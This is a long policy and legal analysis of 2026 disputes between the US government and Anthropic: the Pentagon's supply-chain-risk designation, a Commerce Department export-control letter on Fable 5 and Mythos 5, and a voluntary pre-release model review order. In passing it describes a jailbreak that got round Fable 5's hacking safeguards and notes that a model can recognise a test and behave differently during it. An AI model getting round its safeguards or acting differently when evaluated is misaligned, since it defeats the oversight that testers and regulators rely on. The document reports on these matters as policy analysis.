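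The D.C. Circuit had to interpret "manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the word neutrally, as meaning to "arrange, operate, or control", according to Anthropic's later petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates how Claude operates by training it to refuse certain tasks. Katsas saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant, because the definition depends on what a supplier does, not why, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

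Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She took "or otherwise manipulate" to mean subversive or deceptive manipulation, because the terms before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", describe hostile acts. Judges often read a general phrase at the end of a list this way. Katsas replied that "manipulate" appears twice in the definition and does not always imply bad intent, according to the National Law Review. He could also point to the older statute, where Congress wrote "adversary" rather than "any person". But "any person" may widen only the range of people who could cause harm, without changing what counts as harm. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggested that it had different threats in mind.

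The choice between these readings greatly affects how much discretion the secretary has. Suppose a company's software will not do something the Pentagon wants. Under the "adversary" reading, the secretary needs some reason to suspect hostility before excluding the company, and a judge can check whether there was one. Under the neutral reading of "manipulate", the refusal itself meets the definition. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review add that a supplier able to cut off service for non-payment or send updates might also qualify. Every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the definition would cover all of them, and the secretary would choose which to exclude. In the delegation model from the previous section, this is like a ceiling set so high that it almost never binds.

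### The evidence of a threat

Michael wrote in his memo that Anthropic could disable its model, or change how the model behaved, in the middle of a military operation. The government abandoned that claim in the California case. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that a deployed model does not change, that the company cannot access it or shut it down, and that the Pentagon and cloud providers test each new model before anyone uses it. Michael repeated the shutdown warning in a declaration on 17 March, but a week later he wrote only about the risk from future updates. The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. In Judge Lin's view, this left only the claim that the Pentagon could not trust this particular company.

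The D.C. Circuit majority relied on the more modest worry that Anthropic, without any secret access, could train its next model to refuse what its contract forbade. Claude had already refused some government requests, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract covered an overseas operation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage" as expected.

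This argument is better than the one in the memo, though some of the evidence for it is thin. The known refusals in the California record involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon tests models on the kinds of task it plans to give them, so it would often find a trained refusal beforehand. But testers cannot try every battlefield situation, and a model can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it. That concern applies equally to Anthropic's competitors. The Pentagon's case for treating Anthropic differently depends on the company's stated wish to prevent certain uses, which gave officials at least some reason to expect refusals from this supplier.

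### Retaliation for speech

Judge Lin blocked the government's measures with a preliminary injunction on 26 March and issued a final ruling for Anthropic on 27 August. She found, centrally, that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech. A company making this claim must show that protected speech was a substantial motive for the government's action. The government must then prove that it would have done the same thing anyway.

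Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his memo that the company's risk level rose partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which officials praised its work and raised no supply-chain concern. Hegseth first threatened the designation after newspapers had reported the dispute. The government argued that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term without speaking publicly, but Judge Lin found that it had not proved this.

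The D.C. Circuit majority reached the opposite conclusion about motive. Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without reprisal, and that the Pentagon kept pursuing a contract even after the company published articles calling for limits. He concluded that officials excluded Anthropic because it refused a term they considered essential.

The Pentagon tolerated Anthropic's general views about AI for years, which is good evidence that it was not punishing the company for them. This is weaker evidence against Judge Lin's finding that the Pentagon punished Anthropic for publicising this dispute. Both judges also relied on the continued negotiations. Judge Katsas thought they showed that the Pentagon did not object to Anthropic's opinions. Judge Lin thought that officials who feared sabotage would not have been close to signing a deal with the company. The Pentagon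 might answer that a deal on its own terms would have removed the danger, but in the California case it argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed.

Michael's memo also listed the company's restrictive terms and its supposed demand for an approval role, so officials probably had more than one motive. The two courts also reviewed different actions. Judge Lin considered Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, which are much harder to explain as a response to a contract dispute than the narrower exclusion before the D.C. Circuit.

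### Notice, alternatives and the written record

The disagreement over procedure is sharper. Officials gave Anthropic no chance to dispute the facts before they acted. Judge Lin held that constitutional due process required one, because a domestic company stood to lose its reputation and its right to compete for federal work, and the government had shown no emergency. With advance notice, Anthropic could also easily have corrected the mistake about remote shutdown. She drew on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier, which required notice before the government labelled Hesai, a Chinese firm, a "Chinese military company".

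The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that the Pentagon needed to act quickly and held that a chance to contest the decision afterwards was enough. Katsas wrote that the department had promptly given Anthropic notice and reasons. Anthropic (2026) states in its appeal brief that it received a letter on 4 March and a formal determination on 19 March, ten days after it sued. The company asked the Pentagon to reconsider, and the answer arrived at the start of June, according to the court docket reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic also argued that an urgent danger was hard to reconcile with requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. The Pentagon could fairly reply that an army cannot abandon a working tool overnight, even if it has good reason to get rid of it.

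The statutes also require officials to consider milder measures. Hegseth declared that none were reasonably available, but Judge Lin found no discussion of any in the record. Hegseth's six identical notices to congressional committees contained no such discussion, although the older statute requires them to include it. Pentagon regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was also negotiating with Anthropic. He said a reorganisation had given his office the job, but nobody had amended the regulation.

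The D.C. Circuit majority accepted the secretary's preference for a "clean break" over a slow and uncertain review of each system that used Claude. It doubted that an ordinary contract termination would have hurt the company less if the Pentagon had given the same national security reasons, and it noted that Anthropic's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion. Judge Lin gave such figures little weight because the growth came while her injunction was protecting the company. According to Anthropic's petition, the majority also treated any procedural failings as harmless because hearing from the company beforehand would not have changed Hegseth's mind. Judge Lin would excuse an error only if it clearly made no difference. If the petition's account is fair, the majority's approach oddly makes required procedures matter less the more firmly an official has made up his mind.

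### Who should decide how the military uses AI

Both sides claim to be defending democracy. The Pentagon argues that voters choose the president who commands the armed forces and the Congress that funds and regulates them, whereas nobody outside Anthropic chose Amodei. Military planners build their systems around the software they buy, so a private supplier that can forbid some lawful uses of it controls part of a decision that belongs to elected officials. On this view, the government should insist on terms that leave all lawful uses to its own judgement.

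Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute made a version of this argument in an AFPI statement after the California ruling. He agreed with Judge Lin that national security must not end judicial review, and that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business. But he objected to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

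Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The argument is weaker where it treats a contract restriction as a veto. The Pentagon had bought Claude with both prohibitions in place, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. A buyer with other options can reject a supplier's terms. But the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to switch, during what the D.C. Circuit called an active military conflict, and in that time a supplier's terms could restrict operations in ways that no voter had approved.

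The argument on Anthropic's side is that a promise to use AI lawfully restricts the Pentagon only as much as the law does, and that the Pentagon has a large say in what the promise means. Its main policy on autonomous weapons is a department directive, which it can rewrite. Surveillance statutes lag behind what AI can do, and government lawyers are usually the first to decide how an old statute applies to a new tool. Courts rarely get the chance to correct those lawyers, because people targeted by a secret programme seldom learn of it. The argument also holds that since a company can decline to sell, it should be able to sell for some purposes and not others.

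This shows that "all lawful uses" is a loose limit, but not that a company is the right body to set a tighter one. Anthropic could change its restrictions whenever it liked, the public has no way to question or replace its managers, and another supplier might impose no restrictions at all. Congress can fill any gap in surveillance law, and its rule would bind the Pentagon and every supplier. In the meantime, the company's terms are one of the few practical restraints, which is a reason to tolerate them even without much confidence in the company.

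The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because elected officials can set military policy while private companies remain free not to take part. Amodei's offer to help the Pentagon switch suppliers was consistent with both principles, but using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its models would not have been. It is harder to say what the government may do to a company that refuses.

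### Stopping purchases and shutting a company out

The Pentagon could have stopped buying from Anthropic. Judge Lin wrote that it was free to choose its AI supplier, and her March injunction expressly allowed it to switch to another. Agencies routinely end contracts under rules that let the contractor claim what it is owed. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, observes that the Pentagon instead relied on a rarely used statute.

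Exclusion goes further because it controls what other companies may buy. The March order barred defence contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work. The government argued that it needed this power because Anthropic could still reach military systems as a subcontractor. The gap is real, since a prime contractor could build Claude into a weapons system after the Pentagon had stopped buying it directly. Judge Lin noted that Michael had not mentioned the problem in his memo, and that ordinary procurement rules also appear to deal with risky subcontractors. Those rules give a company procedural protections before the government excludes it, so the choice of statute decided whether Anthropic would get a hearing first.

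Hegseth's post of 27 February went much further, forbidding military contractors to deal with Anthropic at all, even on work unrelated to defence. The government admitted in court that no statute allowed this. But its lawyers refused to accept an injunction against that part of the post, and told the judge that the department "will take action as needed". They argued that the post had no legal effect, so there was nothing to review. Judge Lin disagreed, because Hegseth, as head of the department, had issued an unqualified command and could enforce it by quietly giving contracts to other firms. Without such a ruling, officials could impose an unlawful ban through an announcement and then escape review by calling it informal.

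While the post was in effect, law firms advised clients to reconsider their relationships with Anthropic, and more than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm. Justice Department lawyers later described a narrower ban in the California case, telling the judge that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, by the law firm Wiley. Even the exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld is unclear in scope. It covers products that a contractor uses "as part of the performance of" a contract, and the National Law Review's lawyers ask whether that includes an accounting tool running on Claude. They expect some contractors to drop Anthropic entirely to be safe.

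### Deference and the dissent's warning

Judges generally defer to the executive on national security, and they have good reasons. They see few military secrets and do not have to use the equipment in combat. Wrongly blocking the Pentagon may also do more harm than wrongly siding with it. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the exclusion during the case, it framed the choice in a way that clearly favored the Pentagon, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI in wartime, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

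But the comparison leaves out some harms. The military lost a product that its own secretary had praised. Trade associations told Judge Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process, and 38 people working at major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing the technology's dangers. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers, who cared about the military's interests even if they may have misjudged them, also filed briefs supporting Anthropic in Washington.

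Deference also applied to only some of the questions before the court. Since *Loper Bright*, judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, and the majority presented its reading of "manipulate" as the plain meaning of the text. It then deferred to Hegseth on whether he had adequate grounds to see a risk and to reject milder measures. Each step is defensible on its own, but together they allow the secretary to exclude almost any software supplier, subject to a light check on his reasons.

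Judge Lin said she was deferring too. Many of her objections required no military expertise. A judge can tell whether officials wrote down their reasons before or after announcing the result, whether the right person assessed the risk, and whether the government keeps changing its story. Courts can apply this kind of review strictly and still leave predictions about danger to the Pentagon. Congress could also have checked the decision, but its committees received notices without the required discussion of alternatives and did not ask for more. The older statute also lets the secretary limit disclosure of a determination, and Congress barred certain court challenges when he does so, although according to Lawfare there are several ways around the bar. The government did not test the bar here and filed its whole record publicly.

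Henderson warned that the next contractor to enforce lawful restrictions in good faith will face a choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The majority's supporters can answer that the secretary must still find a national security need, and that excluding useful suppliers hurts the Pentagon itself. Both constrain the secretary, but the threat can work without being carried out. Hegseth had already made it on 24 February, when he gave Anthropic a choice between accepting his term and being designated. A supplier with less money than Anthropic would probably have signed. The warning seems about right for AI developers, though it may be overstated for companies that sell office software, whose refusals would rarely seem to matter to national security.

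On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority's rule gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also challenged the rulings on notice, due process and retaliation. The government opposed the petition on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and the court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

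Judge Lin's judgment allowed civilian agencies to use Claude again, but Anthropic is still excluded from Pentagon work. The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products by early October. A rehearing would reopen the case but would not by itself lift the exclusion. If Anthropic then won, it could compete for defence contracts again, though the Pentagon could still buy from someone else.

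## The June 2026 export-control order on Anthropic's models

The Pentagon's exclusion restricted what the military and its contractors could buy from Anthropic. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to restrict who could use two of the company's models anywhere in the world. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did this with an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department does not have to issue a public rule first or publish the letter afterwards.

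### How an is-informed letter works

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Most of its controls are published rules that list an item or a foreign buyer and bind every exporter, but an is-informed letter binds only the company that receives it. According to Just Security, BIS has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, and broader public restrictions often followed.

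Lutnick cited two sources of authority in his letter to Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a regulation, section 744.22(b). BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* says the bureau may tell a company "individually by specific notice" that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence services in China, Russia, Venezuela or several other countries. BIS reviews applications for these licences with a presumption of denial. The other was the emerging-technologies section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the secretary impose interim controls, for instance by informing a company that it needs a licence.

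Congress left few outside checks on these powers. It exempted the department's work under the 2018 law from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review, apart from two exceptions that concern penalties (50 U.S.C. § 4821). A company that receives a letter therefore has no right under that Act to comment beforehand or to have a judge review whether the decision was arbitrary or capricious. It can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded their powers, but such claims are harder to win. Congressional committees are entitled to advance notice when the president proposes to amend the export regulations, but a letter to one company does not amend them.

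Under the section on emerging technologies, as published on FindLaw, the secretary's power covers technology that officials have identified through a process with a notice and comment period. This safeguard comes from the export law itself, so the exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act does not remove it. The government could reply that an interim control is useful only if officials can act before that process ends.

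### Whether using a model is an export

Anthropic's customers send prompts over the internet and get answers back, without receiving a copy of its models. If this exchange is not an export, Lutnick had little power over ordinary users, wherever they lived.

The regulations treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Lutnick used this "deemed export" rule to cover foreign nationals living in America who are not permanent residents, including those employed by Anthropic. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a strong case that answering a prompt releases no technology, because the user never sees the model's source code or its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. BIS itself said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. Mayer Brown's lawyers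 add that BIS issued three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 treating remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend those controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought BIS lacked the power.

The government could answer that a foreign laboratory might put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own system on the replies, a technique called distillation that Anthropic has itself complained about. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), offers another argument. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. This theory would support a ban on certain answers, but it fits poorly with a ban on using the model at all. The government's case is strongest for employees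 who handle the weights, since anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. Even there, Rozenshtein notes, the order risked locking out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The order's worldwide reach is also hard to reconcile with a regulation that names particular countries. Officials could respond that a Chinese intelligence officer can easily pose as a customer in Canada. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but they know of no precedent for using this regulation to require a licence for every foreign person.

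The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, objects that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. Anthropic's control of access to its models was an effective chokepoint, as the shutdown showed, but the company had no way to tell foreigners from Americans.

### From the letter to the lifting of controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June and included a threat of criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. By midnight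 the company had switched off both models for everyone.

In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed organisations listed in an annex to use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's foreign staff use it again. Fable 5 remained offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

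The controls lasted eighteen days, and the public had no access to Fable 5 for about nineteen days. S&P Global called the outcome a partial reversal, but Anthropic and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) both report that the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

The public learned the government's reasons in pieces. Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Six days later, the department had still given no official public explanation (Duncan, 2026, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*).

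David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, wrote on social media on 13 June that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way round the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the hacking abilities of Mythos 5. By his account, officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and he refused. The administration then acted "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware, and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the problem. A senior official complained in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the company had not taken the government's request seriously enough.

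Anthropic had already put its case in a statement on the evening of 12 June, soon after the letter arrived. It wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which mostly consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the technique had exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It argued that no company can make a model completely resistant to such techniques, so applying this standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. It also repeated that government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

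The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic refused to cooperate. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within ninety minutes, and that executives were in touch with the White House within fifteen minutes. Both accounts could be partly true, since officials who thought they faced an emergency may well have taken a request for evidence as a refusal.

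More is known about the technical dispute, though mostly from Anthropic. In its 30 June post, the company confirmed that Amazon's researchers had found the technique. It also disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement had not mentioned. Anthropic reported that every model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If so, removing Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers.

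But officials also had to consider what else the technique might let people do. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards. The company had said that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of hacking. It thought monitoring made the remaining risk acceptable, but a government could reasonably think that a company should not make that judgement alone.

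Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners. An earlier dispute may explain this restriction, which the jailbreak does not. Duncan reports that officials had considered export controls after Anthropic gave a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos, but held off when Anthropic withdrew that access.

Some observers suspected that the order continued the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth celebrated it, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. But the warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic with no obvious wish to see it punished, and the department lifted the controls in less than three weeks. The evidence for retaliation is much weaker here than in the California case.

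### What Congress could find out

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked for the evidence of a military-intelligence risk. They also asked whether the department had followed the notice and interagency process for emerging technologies, whether it had tested rival models against the same standard, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the flaw, and who would decide when to restore access. They requested answers by 26 June and offered to meet in a classified setting.

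These were the right questions, but the four members had no power of their own to make Lutnick answer them. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, had a stronger tool. In July she invoked a statutory power to demand information about exports of AI chips to China, according to the committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). Under Bovens's test, the House members could ask for information and start a public debate, but they had no direct way to impose a consequence.

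Kessler, who runs BIS, answered some questions in person at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing in July. Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks. Pressed on whether BIS had done this evaluation, he pointed to the testing body CAISI. In S&P Global's account of the hearing, he did not describe what CAISI had found. The omission matters because Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both its original and its improved safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

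Kessler defended the lack of interagency review by explaining that the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter. Lutnick had relied on both the military-intelligence regulation and the section on emerging technologies. Kessler's explanation fits the regulation, which mentions only BIS. It fits the section less well, because Congress required an interagency process for identifying emerging technologies. Review would have been useful whether or not the law required it. Axios reported that losing the models had weakened the cyber defences of allies around the world, a problem that the State Department was well placed to raise.

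The hearing came closer to full accountability than the House letter did. Members questioned the responsible official in public, and several criticised him. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government increasingly makes policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Members could also have used the bureau's budget as a sanction. BIS was asking to increase its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, and the Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Congress could make the increase conditional on published criteria for restricting AI models. Refusing the money outright would weaken enforcement against chip smugglers, which many of the same members want to strengthen.

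A court could have imposed a more direct consequence. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, asked a federal judge in Washington to set the order aside (The Next Web, 2026). Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers, a claim that would have tested whether using a model is an export. The controls ended a week later, leaving the judge little to block. Anthropic had the most at stake but chose to negotiate. It had confidentially filed for a stock market listing that month, and a long lawsuit with its newest models offline would have made it harder to attract investors.

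### Speed, secrecy and the private settlement

The best defence of the letter is that it took effect within hours. If a jailbreak really could turn a public chatbot into a cyberweapon, officials could not wait months for a published rule. They may also have had intelligence about foreign military interest in the models that they could not safely publish.

I find the argument from speed convincing for the first few days. By 15 June Anthropic's technical staff were meeting officials in Washington, and the department had time to explain itself while the talks continued. The need for secrecy justifies withholding the jailbreak and the intelligence, but the department could still have said publicly what kind of ability triggers a restriction and what kind of fix ends one. It could also have shown more to people it trusted, since Anthropic had received a Top Secret facility clearance for its military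 work and the House members had offered a classified meeting.

Instead, the two sides settled the matter in private. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei kept a low profile to reduce friction, according to Fortune (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes the talks as daily and intense. Anthropic trained a new safety filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. It also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and a large amount of computing power for government research. DW reported that Lutnick cited commitments by the company when he lifted the controls.

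The government can fairly count this as a success, because it got a specific fix and closer cooperation in eighteen days, faster than any rulemaking could have. Regulators often settle with companies, but some, including the Federal Trade Commission, publish proposed settlements and invite comments, so that other companies can see what the regulator expects. Nobody outside these talks can tell whether the new filter, the promises or a calmer second look at Amazon's report persuaded Lutnick. Some of the promises also continued work that Anthropic was already doing with the government. Other developers therefore cannot learn from the episode how strong their safeguards need to be.

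Writing a standard would be difficult, since the industry has no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion. The companies have an interest in a lenient scale, so the government should set the thresholds itself. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest publishing them through a holding category that BIS already uses for newly controlled items. Congress could also make any is-informed letter about an AI model expire after a month unless the department publishes its criteria.

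Even without a standard, the order works as a warning. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary review process in the president's June executive order. Foreign customers also reacted, and the Congressional Research Service notes reports of renewed efforts abroad to rely less on American technology. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and warned that it undercuts global AI safety.

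In November BIS did publish a rule on remote access, but it covered access to advanced chips. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, although Congress gave the Commerce secretary the power to control emerging technologies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also deleted a control on the weights of advanced models that the administration had never enforced. The rule contains no test for when the Commerce Department might send another letter like the one Anthropic received.

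## Voluntary review of new models before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. The order set up a process in which AI developers can let the government examine their most capable models before release. Taking part is optional, yet by the end of June OpenAI was withholding a finished model from the public because officials had asked it to. In July, Kessler told the House committee that the department had tools to use against companies that ignored the process.

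### What the order provides

An executive order tells federal agencies what to do. The AI governance consultant Michelle De Mooy points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that a president cannot use one to impose new duties on companies unless a statute already grants that power. Trump named no statute in this order and relied on his general authority as president.

In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cyber defence agency, CISA) sixty days to set up the process. They had to develop classified tests of how well a model can hack and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials,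 including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. Because the tests measure only cyber abilities, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early. If a model is very good at finding software flaws, early access is meant to let hospitals, banks and utilities find and fix their own flaws before attackers can use the model.

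In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though summaries, including King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, often describe them as coming before public release. A developer could therefore wait up to 30 days for the government and then wait again during the partners' head start, for which the order sets no time limit.

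Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not go to court to enforce the 30-day limit if officials kept its model for 45 days.

### The abandoned May draft

Trump almost signed a stricter version on 21 May. The White House had invited the leaders of five AI companies to the ceremony but cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington, according to Lawfare. The leaked draft in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* is nearly identical to the final order, with the same secret benchmarks, the same role for the NSA's director and the same clause ruling out mandatory licensing. The main difference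 is that the draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access.

Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the draft and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. David Sacks had reportedly argued to him the night before that AI companies were already cooperating, that federal review could slow them down, and that a voluntary process might one day become mandatory. SiliconANGLE (2026) relayed a report that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also opposed the draft and that OpenAI supported it. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders had urged Trump to sign the draft and called for more government oversight of dangerous models.

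Twelve days later, the period had shrunk from 90 days to 30. Presidents do not have to consult the public on executive orders, so people outside this small group could read the draft only because someone leaked it.

### GPT-5.6 and Astra

Officials were influencing releases before the framework existed. OpenAI showed them GPT-5.6 for about a month before launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed it at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The request for a phased release came out of talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office. Altman told staff in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" (The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*). OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger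 the release, but it had not expected officials to approve each customer or the launch to include only about 20 partners.

The preview began on 26 June. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users and businesses. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch, and the public got the model the next day, thirteen days after the preview began. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026), Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in which OpenAI made many changes.

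OpenAI also said that government leaders had given it a green light. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. That may be legally accurate, since OpenAI needed no permission, but it is hard to reconcile with officials vetting the preview's customers one by one.

By early September the framework was in place, and OpenAI submitted its next major model, Astra, for review. Astra was the first to reach OpenAI's highest level of cybersecurity risk. Altman called the process "productive", but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the companies nor the administration has to release results, or even say whether a company took part.

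### A framework that companies had to memorise

The White House said officials had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that White House staff presented the final version to these three companies, Meta, Nvidia and several others on 4 August. The companies could not scan or photograph the document, so some have been working from memory (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026).

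Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that the last two conditions are not clearly defined. One source said the government in effect tells developers that they know when they are making a new frontier model, "you know what I mean". During the review, a developer limits its own employees' access to the model, stores it in a high-security environment and logs everyone who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, which may bring in more expertise but also makes it harder for outsiders to tell who made a decision.

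Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that are almost ready for release. Tests on an early version may not predict what the final one can do. But by then the company has spent most of the money and probably planned a launch, so any restriction will be expensive and the company will be under pressure to agree to whatever ends the review.

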